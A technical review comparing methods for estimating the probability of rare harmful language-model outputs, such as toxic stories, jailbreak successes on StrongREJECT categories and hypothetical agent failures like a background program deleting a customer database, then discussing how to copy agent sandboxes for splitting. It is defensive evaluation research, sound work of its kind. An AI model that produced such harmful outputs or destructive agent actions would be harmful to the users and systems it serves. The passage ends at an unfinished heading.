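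| Live prefixes that the score marks as promising | Relative error |
|---|---|
| 100% | 118% |
| 90% | 131% |
| 81% | 141% |
| 50% | 173% |
| 10% (no better than chance) | 207% |

Plain sampling has a relative error of 141% here, so the weighted ensemble improves on it only if the score identifies at least about four-fifths of the live prefixes. Missed prefixes increase the error because they fall in a group with 90% of the probability but only half of the walkers. Each walker in that group has a large weight, and the program may drop a live one when it redraws the group.

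### The toxic-story experiment

Liu and colleagues tested several scores on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes simple children's stories. In the prompt, a girl finds a huge old cabinet in the living room and tries to open it, and the text ends with "when suddenly". The target event was a continuation that the toxicity classifier ToxiGuardrail scored beyond a fixed cut-off. Each estimate could use up to 14,336 samples, and the results cover 40 random seeds. The reference value was 0.0000124.

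The simplest score was the classifier's rating of the unfinished story. Liu and colleagues expected this to work poorly early in a story, because it measures how toxic the text already is, and a story that later becomes toxic may begin like any other. They therefore also tried the model's hidden states, its internal activations at a given layer. The program used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group stories with similar hidden states. From the eighth checkpoint on, it grouped them by the classifier's rating instead.

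The model computes hidden states from the prompt and the prefix, so they contain no information that isn't in the text. But they may summarise the prefix in a way that reflects where the story is heading. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which hidden states predicted the safety of a reply soon after it began.

They compared three versions of this hybrid score with random groups, the classifier's rating alone, and two other methods given the same budget: twisted sequential Monte Carlo and Angell and colleagues' method of sampling from a steered model. Estimates and standard deviations are in millionths.

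| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Zero estimates | Samples that were hits | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 12.4 | 29.4 | 84% | 0.001% | 1 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 13.7 | 43.1 | 12.5% | 44.7% | 0.47 (calculated) |
| Steered model | 16.7 | 37.2 | 10.9% | 45.0% | 0.63 (calculated) |
| Random groups | 21.4 | 70.0 | 91.2% | 0.1% | 0.18 |
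| Classifier's rating throughout | 18.6 | 47.9 | 5.9% | 97.3% | 0.38 |
| Layer 3, latest token, then rating | 11.9 | 29.3 | 8.8% | 54.0% | 1.01 |
| Layer 3 and final layer, latest token, then rating | 12.5 | 20.7 | 5.9% | 53.8% | 2.02 |
| Layer 4, average over tokens, then rating | 12.9 | 20.0 | 2.9% | 76.7% | 2.16 |

A gain of 2.16 means 14,336 samples with the best score were worth about 31,000 plain ones, before counting the computation for scoring and clustering.

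Random groups were bound to do worse than plain sampling, because they direct no extra computation towards toxic stories and every redraw adds noise.

The classifier's rating also did worse than plain sampling, even though 97.3% of the samples were hits. Early on, the rating probably separates stories by differences that have little to do with how they end. The program then copies the few stories that happen to score high many times, and ends up with a lot of closely related hits. A high hit rate is therefore poor evidence that a score works. The effective sample size is poor evidence too, since it was 751 for the rating alone and 752 for the best hybrid, although their variances differed by a factor of almost six.

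### How much the experiment shows

The published spreads are standard deviations between single estimates. Plain sampling with 14,336 replies has a variance of 0.0000124/14,336. Dividing this by the square of each spread reproduces all five gains that Liu and colleagues report. The same calculation gives the figures for the two rival methods, whose gains they do not report. On this prompt, both rival methods were noisier than plain sampling, although nearly half of their samples were hits.

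Even with the best score, one run has a relative error (the standard deviation divided by the estimate) of about 160%, compared with 237% for plain sampling. The share of zero estimates improves more, from an expected 84% with plain sampling on the same budget to 2.9% of runs with the best hybrid. An evaluator who can do only one run will therefore nearly always get a positive estimate and some toxic stories to read. But because the estimates can't fall below zero, a standard deviation that large suggests that most of them were too low and a few were far too high.

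Ranking the methods by how far their averages are from the reference value means very little. For the best hybrid, the standard error of the average over 40 runs is about a quarter of the estimate, and for random groups it is about half. All seven averages are within one standard error of the reference value, which is based on only about 13 hits.

The gains are more informative, but they are uncertain too. If the estimates followed a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the gain of 2.16 over 40 runs would be 1.3 to 3.2. The real estimates are heavily skewed, so the true range must be wider. An evaluator therefore can't use the difference between 2.16 and 2.02 to choose a layer. The difference between 2.16 and 0.38 is much harder to attribute to chance, and all three hybrids did better than the classifier's rating alone, so replacing the rating early in the story probably did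 help on this prompt.

The last section's doubt about the number of runs also applies to the steered model. If 10.9% of its estimates were zero, there can't have been 40 runs, since four zeros would be 10% and five would be 12.5%.

Liu and colleagues show three hybrids from a larger set of layers and switching points. If they chose these three for their results on this prompt, the best gain is probably an overestimate, because the top result in a noisy comparison is usually partly due to luck. For a second prompt, about a rhinoceros in a forest, they show the same Layer 4 hybrid, but the other two hybrids use different layers and switch at the twelfth checkpoint.

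On the rhinoceros prompt, the classifier's rating alone gave the closest average, 0.6% from the reference value, while the hybrids' averages were 2.0% to 14.4% away. These differences may also be mostly noise, but they don't support the view that hidden states are always better. Liu and colleagues recommend averaging the final layer over all generated tokens because it was comparatively reliable across their settings. It also did better than the judge's score alone in their jailbreak tests.

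Liu and colleagues also used the rhinoceros prompt to test whether samples can be reused after the definition of harm changes. They lowered the toxicity cut-off from 5 to 3 and recalculated every estimate from the saved stories. The hybrids' averages were within 2.1% of the new reference value and the average for the rating alone was off by 14.1%, while the two rivals' averages were about 60% too low. This was a favourable test for the weighted ensemble, because the added stories were milder cases on the same scale. Stories heading for the old cut-off pass the new one first, so the old score had already directed walkers towards it. The test would be harder if the new definition added a kind of harm that the score doesn't reflect.

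### Choosing a score in advance

An evaluator can compare scores by running the whole method with each one, but this takes compute for every run and may favour a score that did well by chance. Wang and colleagues propose a rule that needs less compute for SCARCE, their version of subset simulation. When plain sampling can measure the probability on some test cases, they rank the scores by accuracy on those cases. For handwritten digits, they screened 13 scores on 50 images and tested the best five on 100 others, so the final comparison didn't reuse the images that had been used to choose the five.

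For jailbreaks, plain sampling would take too many runs at the rates of interest, so they compare how each score is distributed over labelled harmless and harmful replies. If G(s) is the share of harmless replies with score s, and B(s) is the share of harmful ones, the rule is to pick the score with the largest value of

separation = sum over s of G(s) × log(G(s) / B(s)).

This is large when most harmless replies have scores that harmful replies rarely have. The calculation runs in one direction only because Wang and colleagues worry most about harmless replies that cross the threshold. In their model, the relative error from these replies is

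(1 − η)/η × (share of ordinary users' replies above the threshold / share of attackers' replies above it),

where η is the assumed share of hostile users. If η is 0.001, half of the attackers' replies pass the threshold and just one ordinary reply in 2,000 does, the estimate is about twice what it should be.

They calculated the separation for each of five attack turns and used the lowest value, since one bad turn can ruin an estimate. The table compares this value with the average error of the six kinds of score, each at its best threshold.

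| Kind of score | Separation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of greatest variation | 2.91 | 2.6% |
| Line from the harmless average to the harmful average | 2.82 | 2.8% |
| Logistic regression | 1.13 | 115% |
| Fisher discriminant | 0.96 | 17% |
| Distance from the harmful cluster | 0.04 | 57% |
| Rotated version of the line between averages | 0.04 | about 4,000% |

The rule identifies the two good scores, but it ranks logistic regression third even though its error was the second largest. Wang and colleagues call the evidence for the rule preliminary. The rank correlation between separation and accuracy is 0.83, but with only six kinds of score, they calculate a 95% interval of 0 to 1. They also tried 14 measures of separation. If all 14 were unrelated to accuracy and to each other, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least one did this well.

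The rule requires labelled failures, which Yang and colleagues expect to be missing. Wang and colleagues had plenty because their automated attacks often succeeded. The best score, the direction of greatest variation, can be constructed without jailbreak labels, but choosing it and correcting its estimates require them.

A bad score also does more harm in SCARCE than in the weighted ensemble, because SCARCE's score helps to define the event. With the distance-based score, SCARCE's estimates stayed at about 0.7 times the reference value as the population grew from 20,000 to 500,000. In a weighted ensemble, the judge determines what counts as a hit, so adding walkers reduces the error.

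For the same reason, an evaluator who uses the weighted ensemble should probably measure separation in the opposite direction. Putting a live prefix in the common group is a worse error, as the table of missed live prefixes showed, than putting a harmless one in the promising group, which only wastes some computation. The evaluator should also compare unfinished replies at each checkpoint, because a score that separates finished replies perfectly may be useless 20 tokens into a reply.

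### Gradual and abrupt behaviours

Some behaviours develop gradually. A reply must pass 10,000 tokens before it reaches 20,000, and a set of dangerous instructions becomes more complete with each step. The prefix value of such a reply can rise from 0.00001 to 0.0001 and then to 0.001, and a score that tracks this rise gives the program several chances to copy the promising walkers.

At the other extreme, a single token decides the outcome and the earlier text gives no sign of it. Suppose a harmful word has a probability of one in ten million at each of 100 positions, whatever the model has written so far. The word would then appear in about one reply in 100,000. Until it does, all prefixes of the same length have practically the same value, so even the ideal score could not separate them. A thousand walkers would have a 1% chance of producing the word, the same as 1,000 plain runs. Sampling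 from an altered model is a much better choice here.

Many sudden failures lie between these extremes, because some situations make them much more likely than others. Suppose one story in a thousand reaches a violent quarrel, and the model uses a slur with probability 0.01 in a quarrel and practically never elsewhere. The overall probability is again 0.00001, but splitting can help here because a score that detects quarrels lets the program make many copies of the few stories that contain one. A toxicity classifier might give a low rating to everything before the slur, but a score based on the model's hidden states could well distinguish quarrels from other scenes. For a behaviour like this, the evaluator should look for a score that detects the circumstances in which it tends to occur.

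If the behaviour is the use of one particular token and the evaluator can see the model's token probabilities, the program can multiply each walker's weight by the token's probability and add up the results, without waiting for the token to appear. Yang and colleagues compute their reference values this way, but without splitting. In the quarrel example, using the probabilities removes most of the noise from the final step.

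An evaluator who has one harmful reply, perhaps from red-teaming, can check whether the behaviour builds up gradually or appears suddenly. The evaluator cuts the reply at every tenth token, has the original model continue each prefix 50 times, and records the share of continuations that are harmful. If the share goes from 4% to 20% to 60%, the behaviour builds up over that stretch. If it jumps from zero to nearly 100% between two cuts, the outcome depends on the ten tokens between them. The test can't show the earlier part of a gradual rise, because 50 continuations will usually include no harmful ones when the chance of a harmful continuation is below about 1%. It also covers only one way of reaching the behaviour.

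### When the score ignores a route

A score can work well for one route to a harm and fail completely for another. Suppose a story model produces hateful stories in two ways, each with a probability of 0.00002. Either insults accumulate from the opening lines, or the story stays polite until a last sentence that makes the whole story cruel. The judge rates both kinds as hateful once they are finished, but its rating of the unfinished text rises only for the first kind.

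Suppose the evaluator divides 1,000 walkers equally among ten groups. By the last checkpoint, the group with the lowest rating contains 99% of the probability but only 100 walkers, each with a weight of about 0.01. All the polite stories that will end cruelly are in this group, and a walker produces one in about one run in 500. That run's estimate rises by 0.01, 250 times the true total of 0.00004. The other 499 runs contain only the first kind of story and give estimates of about 0.00002, half the true value.

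This is an extreme case of apparent bias. Even in 40 runs, there is a 92% chance that the second kind of story never appears. Plain sampling with 1,000 replies would find such a story in about one run in 50, ten times as often, because it doesn't take walkers away from the low-rated group.

The hybrid score offers only partial protection. Grouping by hidden states might separate the second kind of story early on, but those stories return to the low-rated group once the program switches to the classifier's rating. An evaluator could limit the damage by giving the low-rated group more walkers than an equal share, but this would reduce precision for the first route.

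Known failures offer an easy way to check whether the score misses any routes to the behaviour. The evaluator collects harmful replies from red-teaming, user reports and earlier models, cuts them at the planned checkpoints and scores the prefixes. If some of the replies stay in the most common score group at every checkpoint, the score does not detect the route they took. The evaluator can then add a second score that separates them from the rest of that group, or group the walkers by both scores. This test only covers routes that someone has already found.

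## Which approach needs less computation for the same accuracy

Published efficiency gains over plain sampling range from about twofold for the weighted ensemble to more than a thousandfold for Iterative Unalignment. These figures are for different behaviours, include different parts of the computation and use different definitions of accuracy, so they don't show which method an evaluator should use. Nobody has published a test of both methods on the same events.

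### What a fair comparison has to count

Most papers compare methods by the number of replies they generate, which leaves out the computation used by the judge. Plain sampling calls the judge once per reply, while a weighted ensemble that groups walkers by the judge's score also calls it at checkpoints. Suppose generating a reply takes 1 unit of computation, each call to the judge takes 0.1, and the ensemble makes ten calls per walker. A plain reply then takes 1.1 units and a walker takes 2. The best gain in the toxic-story experiment would shrink from 2.16 to 2.16 × 1.1/2, or about 1.2.

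Methods that learn a proposal model or a progress score also have a fixed cost:

total cost = training cost + N × cost per sample.

A paper that counts only N leaves out the computation used for training, so a method that trains a proposal model can appear to need almost none. Whether training reduces total computation depends on how rare the behaviour is and how many estimates share the trained model. Angell and colleagues shared one search across 313 requests, whereas a proposal model trained for one behaviour on one prompt has to save as much computation on that single estimate as its training used.

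An evaluator also needs repeated runs to calculate an error bar. If all the runs use the same trained proposal model, the error bar doesn't include the variation between training runs. Finally, the reference value has to be more precise than the differences between the methods. A reference based on 25 hits has a relative error of 20%, so it can't distinguish a method that is off by 10% from one that is off by 25%.

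### Jailbreaks with 1,024 samples

Liu and colleagues ran their larger test on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using harmful requests from the six categories of StrongREJECT. They compared two versions of the weighted ensemble against twisted sequential Monte Carlo and against Angell and colleagues' steered model. One version grouped walkers by the judge's score throughout, and the other, a hybrid, grouped them by the final layer's hidden states early in the reply. Every method had a total budget of 1,024 samples. The reference values came from 10,000 plain samples.

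The table shows the paper's main results for three categories on Llama-3.1-8B, with five random seeds. All figures are percentages of replies, and those after ± are treated as standard deviations between runs, as in the toxic-story experiment. The first row, which isn't from the paper, is a calculation of what plain sampling would give with 1,024 replies if the reference values were exact.

| Method | Disinformation | Hate and harassment | Illegal goods |
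|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 2.59 ± 0.50 | 3.79 ± 0.60 | 0.25 ± 0.16 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.18 ± 0.54 | 0.79 ± 0.42 | 0 in every run |
| Steered model | 1.79 ± 0.63 | 2.13 ± 0.72 | 0.57 ± 0.13 |
| Weighted ensemble, judge's score | 1.77 ± 0.41 | 2.06 ± 1.18 | 0.40 ± 0.15 |
| Weighted ensemble, hybrid | 2.23 ± 0.52 | 3.19 ± 0.76 | 0.31 ± 0.07 |

The hybrid came closest to the reference value in all three categories. Its averages were 14%, 16% and 26% away, while those of the other methods were between 31% and 129% away. But plain sampling would probably have done as well or better. The average of five plain runs would typically be about 8%, 7% and 27% away, allowing for the uncertainty in both that average and the reference values.

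The hybrid also has no clear advantage over plain sampling in the spread of its estimates. Its spread is about the same for disinformation and larger for hate and harassment. For illegal goods, the rarest category and the one where splitting should help most, its spread is less than half as large (0.07 against 0.16). But with only five runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one, even if the estimates were normally distributed, so the difference could be due to chance.

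These behaviours are too common to be a good test of rare-event methods. The model gives a harmful reply about once in 39 tries for disinformation, once in 26 for hate and harassment, and once in 400 for illegal goods. A plain sample of 1,024 replies would contain about 27, 39 and 3 harmful ones, respectively.

The rival methods also seem to have been working badly. For disinformation, the steered model produced hits in 2.3% of its samples, slightly below the original model's 2.6%. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo found no hits for illegal goods in five runs. Plain sampling would have found about 13 in the same number of replies, with about a three-in-a-million chance of finding none. The trained twist must therefore have made these replies less likely, or the copying must have eliminated them. So the experiment shows that the hybrid did better than two rivals that were failing at this budget,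 but it gives little evidence of how the hybrid compares with them when they work.

All eight averages for the two more common categories are below the reference values, although every method in the table is unbiased in theory. The most likely explanation is apparent bias, because five runs are too few to include many of the rare, very high estimates.

Liu and colleagues also report that the weighted ensemble took less wall-clock time than the two competing methods on comparable GPUs, because it doesn't need to learn a proposal model. Plain sampling doesn't need one either, and it has no checkpoints to slow it down.

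### Reusing samples under a new definition

An evaluator may need more computation for a second estimate if the definition of harm changes. For Liu and colleagues' rhinoceros stories, the table shows how far the averages recalculated from the saved samples were from the reference value as the toxicity cut-off fell.

| Cut-off | Reference probability | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Steered model | Weighted ensemble, judge's score | Weighted ensemble, Layer 4 hybrid |
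|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (original) | 0.000044 | +8% | +3% | +1% | −4% |
| 4.5 | 0.000066 | −16% | −20% | +6% | +3% |
| 4 | 0.000122 | −37% | −36% | −4% | −1% |
| 3 | 0.000289 | −61% | −58% | +14% | −1% |

The four methods can't be ranked at the original cut-off of 5, because the reference value is based on about 46 hits and is uncertain by 15%. At a cut-off of 3, the reference value is based on about 300 hits, which is enough to show that the two rival methods underestimate the probability. Lowering the cut-off added stories with a total probability of about 0.000245, and the rival methods' old samples accounted for less than a third of that.

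An evaluator who used a proposal model would therefore need to build a new one and sample again, which could roughly double the computation. Plain samples are as easy to reuse as those from a weighted ensemble, but 14,336 of them would contain only about four stories above the new cut-off, giving a relative error of about 49%.

### Measuring accuracy in orders of magnitude

Yang and colleagues tested Iterative Unalignment on much rarer events and measured its accuracy differently. For a true probability p and an estimate e, the log error is

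log error = |log₁₀(e/p)|.

An estimate ten times too high or ten times too low has a log error of 1, and an estimate of zero has an infinite log error. Yang and colleagues repeat the estimate many times and report the 95th percentile of the log errors. A 95th percentile of 1 means at least 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth.

They avoid squared error because it can be misleading for importance sampling. An estimate that is too low has a squared relative error of at most 1, while an estimate 100 times the true value has a squared relative error of 9,801. If such overestimates are very rare, a few hundred repetitions will usually miss them, and a method whose estimates are nearly always far too low will look good. In one of their tests, the token with the worst estimates, which were scattered and mostly too low, showed the largest improvement in squared error over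 plain sampling.

To keep 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability p, plain sampling only needs to avoid estimates of zero. With 3/p runs, it gets three hits on average and at least one hit 95% of the time. A single hit gives an estimate of p/3, which is well within the limit. Narrowing the limit to a factor of about 3.2 hardly changes the number of runs needed. A relative error of 10% is a much stricter standard and requires about 100/p runs.

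### Iterative Unalignment down to one in a billion

The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and the larger Gemma-2. Of these events, 246 were a particular token appearing in a story. Replies were 10, 30 or 50 tokens long on GPT-2 Small and 10 on Gemma-2. For each event, Yang and colleagues trained a proposal model on 38,400 replies and then drew 64,000 more to measure its accuracy.

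The table gives the geometric mean requirements for reaching a log error of 1 on GPT-2 Small. Each row covers ten tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. The times include training.

| Reply length | Plain runs | Iterative Unalignment samples | GPU time, plain sampling | GPU time, Iterative Unalignment | Gain in GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 87 million | 349 | 4.7 days | 4 minutes | 1,750 |
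| 30 tokens | 77 million | 255 | 12 days | 11 minutes | 1,660 |
| 50 tokens | 92 million | 1,103 | 25 days | 37 minutes | 949 |

The gain stayed above 800 for all three lengths at every plotted accuracy, down to a factor of about 3.2. The median gain was 5,670 across both models at 80 tokens, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million. Not counting training, Iterative Unalignment needed fewer samples than plain sampling in 230 of the 235 single-token cases compared.

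The failures may have been severe, however. Training for 50-token replies takes about 18 minutes and drawing 1,103 samples takes less than half a minute, yet the average total is 37 minutes. One or two of the ten tokens must have needed far more samples than the others.

Accuracy also fell on the larger model. Gemma-2 needed an average of 1,445 samples for ten-token replies, about four times as many as GPT-2 Small. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2's larger vocabulary, 256,000 tokens compared with about 50,000, may be partly responsible.

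The repeated estimates measure only part of the uncertainty because, for each event, they all came from one proposal model that was trained once and then frozen. An evaluator who trained a new proposal model could get a better or worse result than the published spread suggests.

### When training pays for itself

On GPT-2 Small, training takes as much GPU time as about 46,000 plain runs. For a behaviour with probability p, plain sampling needs 3/p runs to reach a log error of 1, so it finishes before training does if p is above about 0.000065. The results for combinations of common words, also for a log error of 1 and with ten-token replies, show the change in which approach needs less computation.

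| Event | Probability | Plain runs | Iterative Unalignment samples | Gain including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and", in that order | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| "a", "the", "king", in that order | 0.00003 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in that order | 0.0000013 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 0.0000037 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 |

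Iterative Unalignment takes about 60 times as much computation as plain sampling for the first event. The last event is nearly three times as probable as the one above it but needs almost four times as many samples. Yang and colleagues attribute the extra samples to coverage, because the proposal model has to produce the three words in every possible order.

The study also tested events defined by a profanity classifier, which are closer to the judgements an evaluator would make. At the strictest cut-off, with replies of ten tokens, Iterative Unalignment needed 64 samples on GPT-2 Small and 384 on Gemma-2, compared with about 35,000 and 47,000 plain runs. But based on measured training times, training the proposal models would have taken as much computation as 46,000 and 54,000 plain runs, so plain sampling would have needed less computation for a single estimate. These events had probabilities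 of about 0.00009 and 0.00006, so the study doesn't show how the method performs on much rarer profanity.

Even this classifier just adds up a fixed weight for every token, so a smooth surrogate is easy to build. A judge that reads a whole reply and decides whether the instructions would work can't be written as a simple sum like this.

The 800-fold gain is for single tokens, where an evaluator least needs Iterative Unalignment. For the rarest token in 50-token replies, with a probability of about 0.000000004, adding up the original model's probabilities for the token over 1,024,000 ordinary runs gave a relative error of 0.74%. A thousand runs would therefore give a relative error of about 24%, with no training. Yang and colleagues deliberately left this method out of the comparison because they use tokens as stand-ins for behaviours for which it isn't possible.

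### The rivals in these tests

Yang and colleagues didn't run either of the two competing methods that Liu and colleagues used, the steered model of Angell and colleagues and the learned twist from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. Both methods need samples that show the rare behaviour, and at a rate of one in a billion neither would have any.

A variant of twisted sequential Monte Carlo with no learned twist was on average 0.87 times as efficient as plain sampling, across ten target tokens with probabilities between one in a million and one in a billion. At each prefix, it generated 20 two-token continuations, recorded the target token's log-probability at each step, and averaged the result over the continuations. It then copied the prefixes with higher scores.

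This variant is the closest published work to a test of splitting on these events, because it used a score to choose which prefixes to copy and left the language model's parameters unchanged. Yang and colleagues found that repeated copying concentrated the walkers on a few high-scoring prefixes. A weighted ensemble limits this by keeping at least one walker in every occupied group, so this result doesn't show that a weighted ensemble would also fail. The score also looked only two tokens ahead, so it could detect that the target was likely to come next, but not that a story was moving towards a topic where the target might appear 30 tokens later.

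Yang and colleagues also tried steering vectors chosen by the cross-entropy method, which samples many vectors, keeps those whose replies score highest and moves the search towards them. These vectors gave large gains on some ten-token replies but no measurable gain on 50-token replies. Steering vectors trained with gradients did better, and changing the model's parameters did better still.

Yang and colleagues adapted Dorman and colleagues' path sampling method to single tokens and ran it on five. They used the target's average log-probability as the score and ran ten chains at each of ten tilts, evaluating 128,000 replies in total. They counted each reply as half the computation of a plain run, since a step rewrites only the end of a reply. By that count, path sampling used 1.38 times as much computation as Iterative Unalignment, including the latter's training.

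| True probability | Iterative Unalignment | Path sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000616 | 0.000619 | 0.000600 |
| 0.0000115 | 0.0000075 | 0.0000074 |
| 0.0000018 | 0.0000024 | 0 |
| 0.00000012 | 0.000000094 | 0 |
| 0.000000014 | 0.000000013 | 0 |

The two methods were about equally accurate on the two more common tokens. Path sampling found no hits for the other three. Its chains still passed the standard test of whether they agree with one another, so an evaluator relying on that test would have had no warning of the problem.

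Path sampling may have been at a disadvantage, because its tilts were the same for every token and seem to have been too weak. For the most common token, they raised the hit rate only from 0.06% to 0.10%. Path sampling might have found some of the rarer tokens with stronger tilts, but these would also have made it harder for the chains to move. Iterative Unalignment, by contrast, adjusts its own balance during training between producing hits and staying close to the original model.

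### Why a gain of 2 and a gain of 800 may be closer than they look

Liu and colleagues measure gains by variance, and Yang and colleagues by the 95th percentile of the log error, which can make a large difference. In the toxic-story experiment, the best hybrid had a gain of 2.16 by variance. But with 14,336 samples it returned zero in only 2.9% of runs, while plain sampling needs about 242,000 samples to get that rate down to 5%. By Yang and colleagues' measure, the hybrid's gain could therefore be as high as 17, if nearly all its other estimates were within a factor of ten. The published averages don't show whether they were. The result is also fragile, because the 2.9% probably represents a single run that returned zero.

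The other methods in that experiment would have an infinite error on the same measure, because the steered model, twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the weighted ensemble based on the judge's score alone all returned zero in more than 5% of runs.

A low log error can also hide mistakes that matter for safety. Suppose a behaviour can arise by two routes, each accounting for half its probability, and a proposal model almost never takes one of them. Nearly every estimate is then half the true value, which gives a log error of only 0.3, well below 1. Even a method that missed 89% of the probability could pass. The measure also ignores the worst 5% of runs, which is where the huge overestimates caused by poor coverage tend to be. An evaluator can use it to judge whether a risk is nearer one in a million or one in a billion, but not whether a new model is 30% safer than the last.

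### The missing comparisons

The most important missing test is a comparison of the weighted ensemble and Iterative Unalignment on the same events. It would be fairly easy to run because Yang and colleagues have published their code and reference values, and the log-probability they use as a surrogate could also serve as a progress score.

The theory of splitting isn't enough to predict the result. For the ten-token replies, the average probability is about 0.000000034, and Iterative Unalignment uses as much GPU time as 50,000 plain runs. With the same number of replies, the idealised splitting algorithm would have a relative error of about 8%, far better than a factor of ten. Real splitting would approach this only if the score ranked prefixes almost perfectly by their chance of producing the token. With a poor score, it could do worse than plain sampling, as the twisted variant did.

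Liu and colleagues compared the weighted ensemble with the 2024 form of twisted sequential Monte Carlo, not with the multilevel version. The older form probably performed badly in the jailbreak test because it had too few hits, so the multilevel version would have been a stronger baseline. No published test compares Iterative Unalignment with Angell and colleagues' method either. One suits behaviours with a smooth surrogate and the other those with known examples, so a fair test would need behaviours that have both.

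Most of the figures in this field come from the people who proposed the best-performing method, and who also chose the events, the budgets and the settings for the competing methods. Wu and Hilton are a partial exception because they introduced both of the approaches they compared. In their tests, importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. But when *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* added a splitting method to that benchmark, which method did best depended on how heavily the loss penalised underestimates.

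### Where each approach has the advantage

Plain sampling is hard to improve on for behaviours more common than about one in 1,000. It needs about 3,000 replies to estimate the rate within a factor of ten and 100,000 for a relative error of 10%, and it has no settings that can be chosen badly. Nothing in the jailbreak results justifies using another method at these rates.

For behaviours with a probability of around one in 10,000, the best published result is from Angell and colleagues, whose method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires examples of the behaviour, access to the model's activations, and enough similar prompts to spread the search's computation across them. The result is also less certain than it looks, because their reference values at that probability are based on very few occurrences of the behaviour.

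For probabilities below about one in 100,000, Iterative Unalignment has by far the strongest evidence for whole replies, but that evidence covers only short replies and events with an excellent surrogate. It also requires access to the model's parameters. The weighted ensemble needs no comparable fixed computation, so it could be the better choice for a single estimate at moderate rarity. For example, if it needed a tenth as many runs as plain sampling, it would use less computation than Iterative Unalignment on GPT-2 Small for any probability above about 0.0000065. If it needed half as many, the threshold would be about 0.00003.

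The weighted ensemble also has the advantages that its samples remain usable if the definition of the behaviour changes and that an outside evaluator can use it. But nobody has reported results for walkers grouped by a text-embedding model, and the version based on the judge's score did worse than plain sampling on the story about the cabinet and had no consistent advantage over it on jailbreaks. Without a better score, an outside evaluator should probably use plain sampling.

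## Whether the method extends to agents

An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or sending an email, and reads the result after a program carries it out. Because these actions can delete files or spend money, a failure too rare to appear in testing can still do serious damage. Yang and colleagues give this danger as their reason for studying rare events, but they tested their method on short texts from two small models. Liu and colleagues tested the weighted ensemble only on single replies. No published study appears to have used splitting to estimate how often a language-model agent misbehaves.

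In principle, the method extends to agents. The proof that weighted copying is unbiased requires a copy to have the same chance of ending in the behaviour as the original. Copying the text ensures this for a text reply, but for an agent the evaluator also has to copy everything outside the text that affects what happens next.

### What a copy has to include

A program that only writes text can go back a step by cutting the end off its transcript. A coding agent's commands change a real computer, and editing the transcript doesn't undo those changes, as Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox*. They argue that files and running programs have to be restored together. If only the files are restored, a program may still hold the contents of a file that no longer exists.

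| Part of the agent's surroundings | What a copy needs |
|---|---|
| Files | Every change so far, including installed software |
| Running programs | Their memory, open files and unfinished work |
| Internal network | Connections between programs in the test environment |
| Simulated user | The conversation so far and any hidden instructions |
| Randomness | Past outcomes unchanged, future outcomes drawn afresh |

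Leaving part of the agent's environment out of a copy can bias the estimate. Suppose an agent sometimes starts a background clean-up program that later deletes a customer database. If the evaluator saves only the files, the running program is missing from every copy, so those deletions never happen there.

*SPROUT* (2026), a system for training software-engineering agents, avoids this problem by banning background processes. Every command finishes before the agent's turn ends, so saving the files and the agent's text is enough. An evaluator could impose the same rule, but the estimate would then apply to an agent that can't start background programs.

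A program's random-number generator is part of its memory. If the evaluator copies it unchanged, ten copies of a simulated shop will receive the same sequence of customers, which makes the copies less informative. The evaluator should give each copy a new seed for future events without changing past ones. For example, if a simulated user started with a secret intention to commit fraud, every copy of that user has to keep it, because the conversation so far depends on it.

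DeltaBox saves an agent's state while the agent waits for the model's next reply, and a separate program holds the connection to the model. For splitting, each copy of the agent would have to send its own request, because copies that received the same reply would all take the same next action.

Copies must also not affect one another. DeltaBox runs many copies inside one virtual machine, where they share the operating system's kernel and any files outside the task's folder. This is acceptable for most code repair, but if one copy deleted a shared file, it would affect the others, and their weights would no longer represent runs of the original agent.

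Some tools for copying agents give the copy information that an evaluator would need to leave out. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns an agent to an earlier state and tells it how previous attempts from that state turned out. This helps the agent solve the task, but an estimate requires the copy to have exactly the same text as its parent, because an agent that has just read about a failed attempt may behave differently.

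### How long copying takes

Engineers have built fast copying tools because search agents often need to backtrack and training can require many attempts from the same starting point. Dong and colleagues measured three systems on a software-repair search. The last column shows how long 10,000 saves and restores would take in sequence, the number needed for 1,000 walkers with ten checkpoints each.

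| System | One save | One restore | 10,000 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | 4.2 hours |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms | 4.1 hours |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms | 2 minutes |

DeltaBox is faster because it saves only what has changed. On average, about 12% of program memory and 0.005% of files changed between steps. Managing saved states took 39% to 51% of total time with the older systems and 1% to 2% with DeltaBox. The comparison comes from DeltaBox's developers. DeltaBox's restore time rises to 9.3 milliseconds when the quickest route isn't available.

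If the program state was not saved, the evaluator has to rebuild it by repeating the agent's earlier actions. In the same study, restoring state this way took 14.2 seconds, and repeating actions took about half of that time. This method is also unreliable for estimation, because a command may not give the same result twice.

Some programs are much harder to copy. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that operate chip-design software, which can occupy tens of gigabytes of memory. The system lets copies share all the memory that none of them has changed. It cut the time for one copy from 86.5 seconds to 1.03, so 10,000 copies would take about three hours instead of ten days. It also runs without administrator rights, which matters on shared computers.

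The storage needed depends on the form of splitting. A weighted ensemble never returns to an earlier checkpoint, so the program can delete old states as soon as it has redrawn the population. The adaptive version that Bréhier and colleagues analyse restarts survivors from earlier points, so the evaluator has to keep states from throughout every run.

### Services that can't be copied

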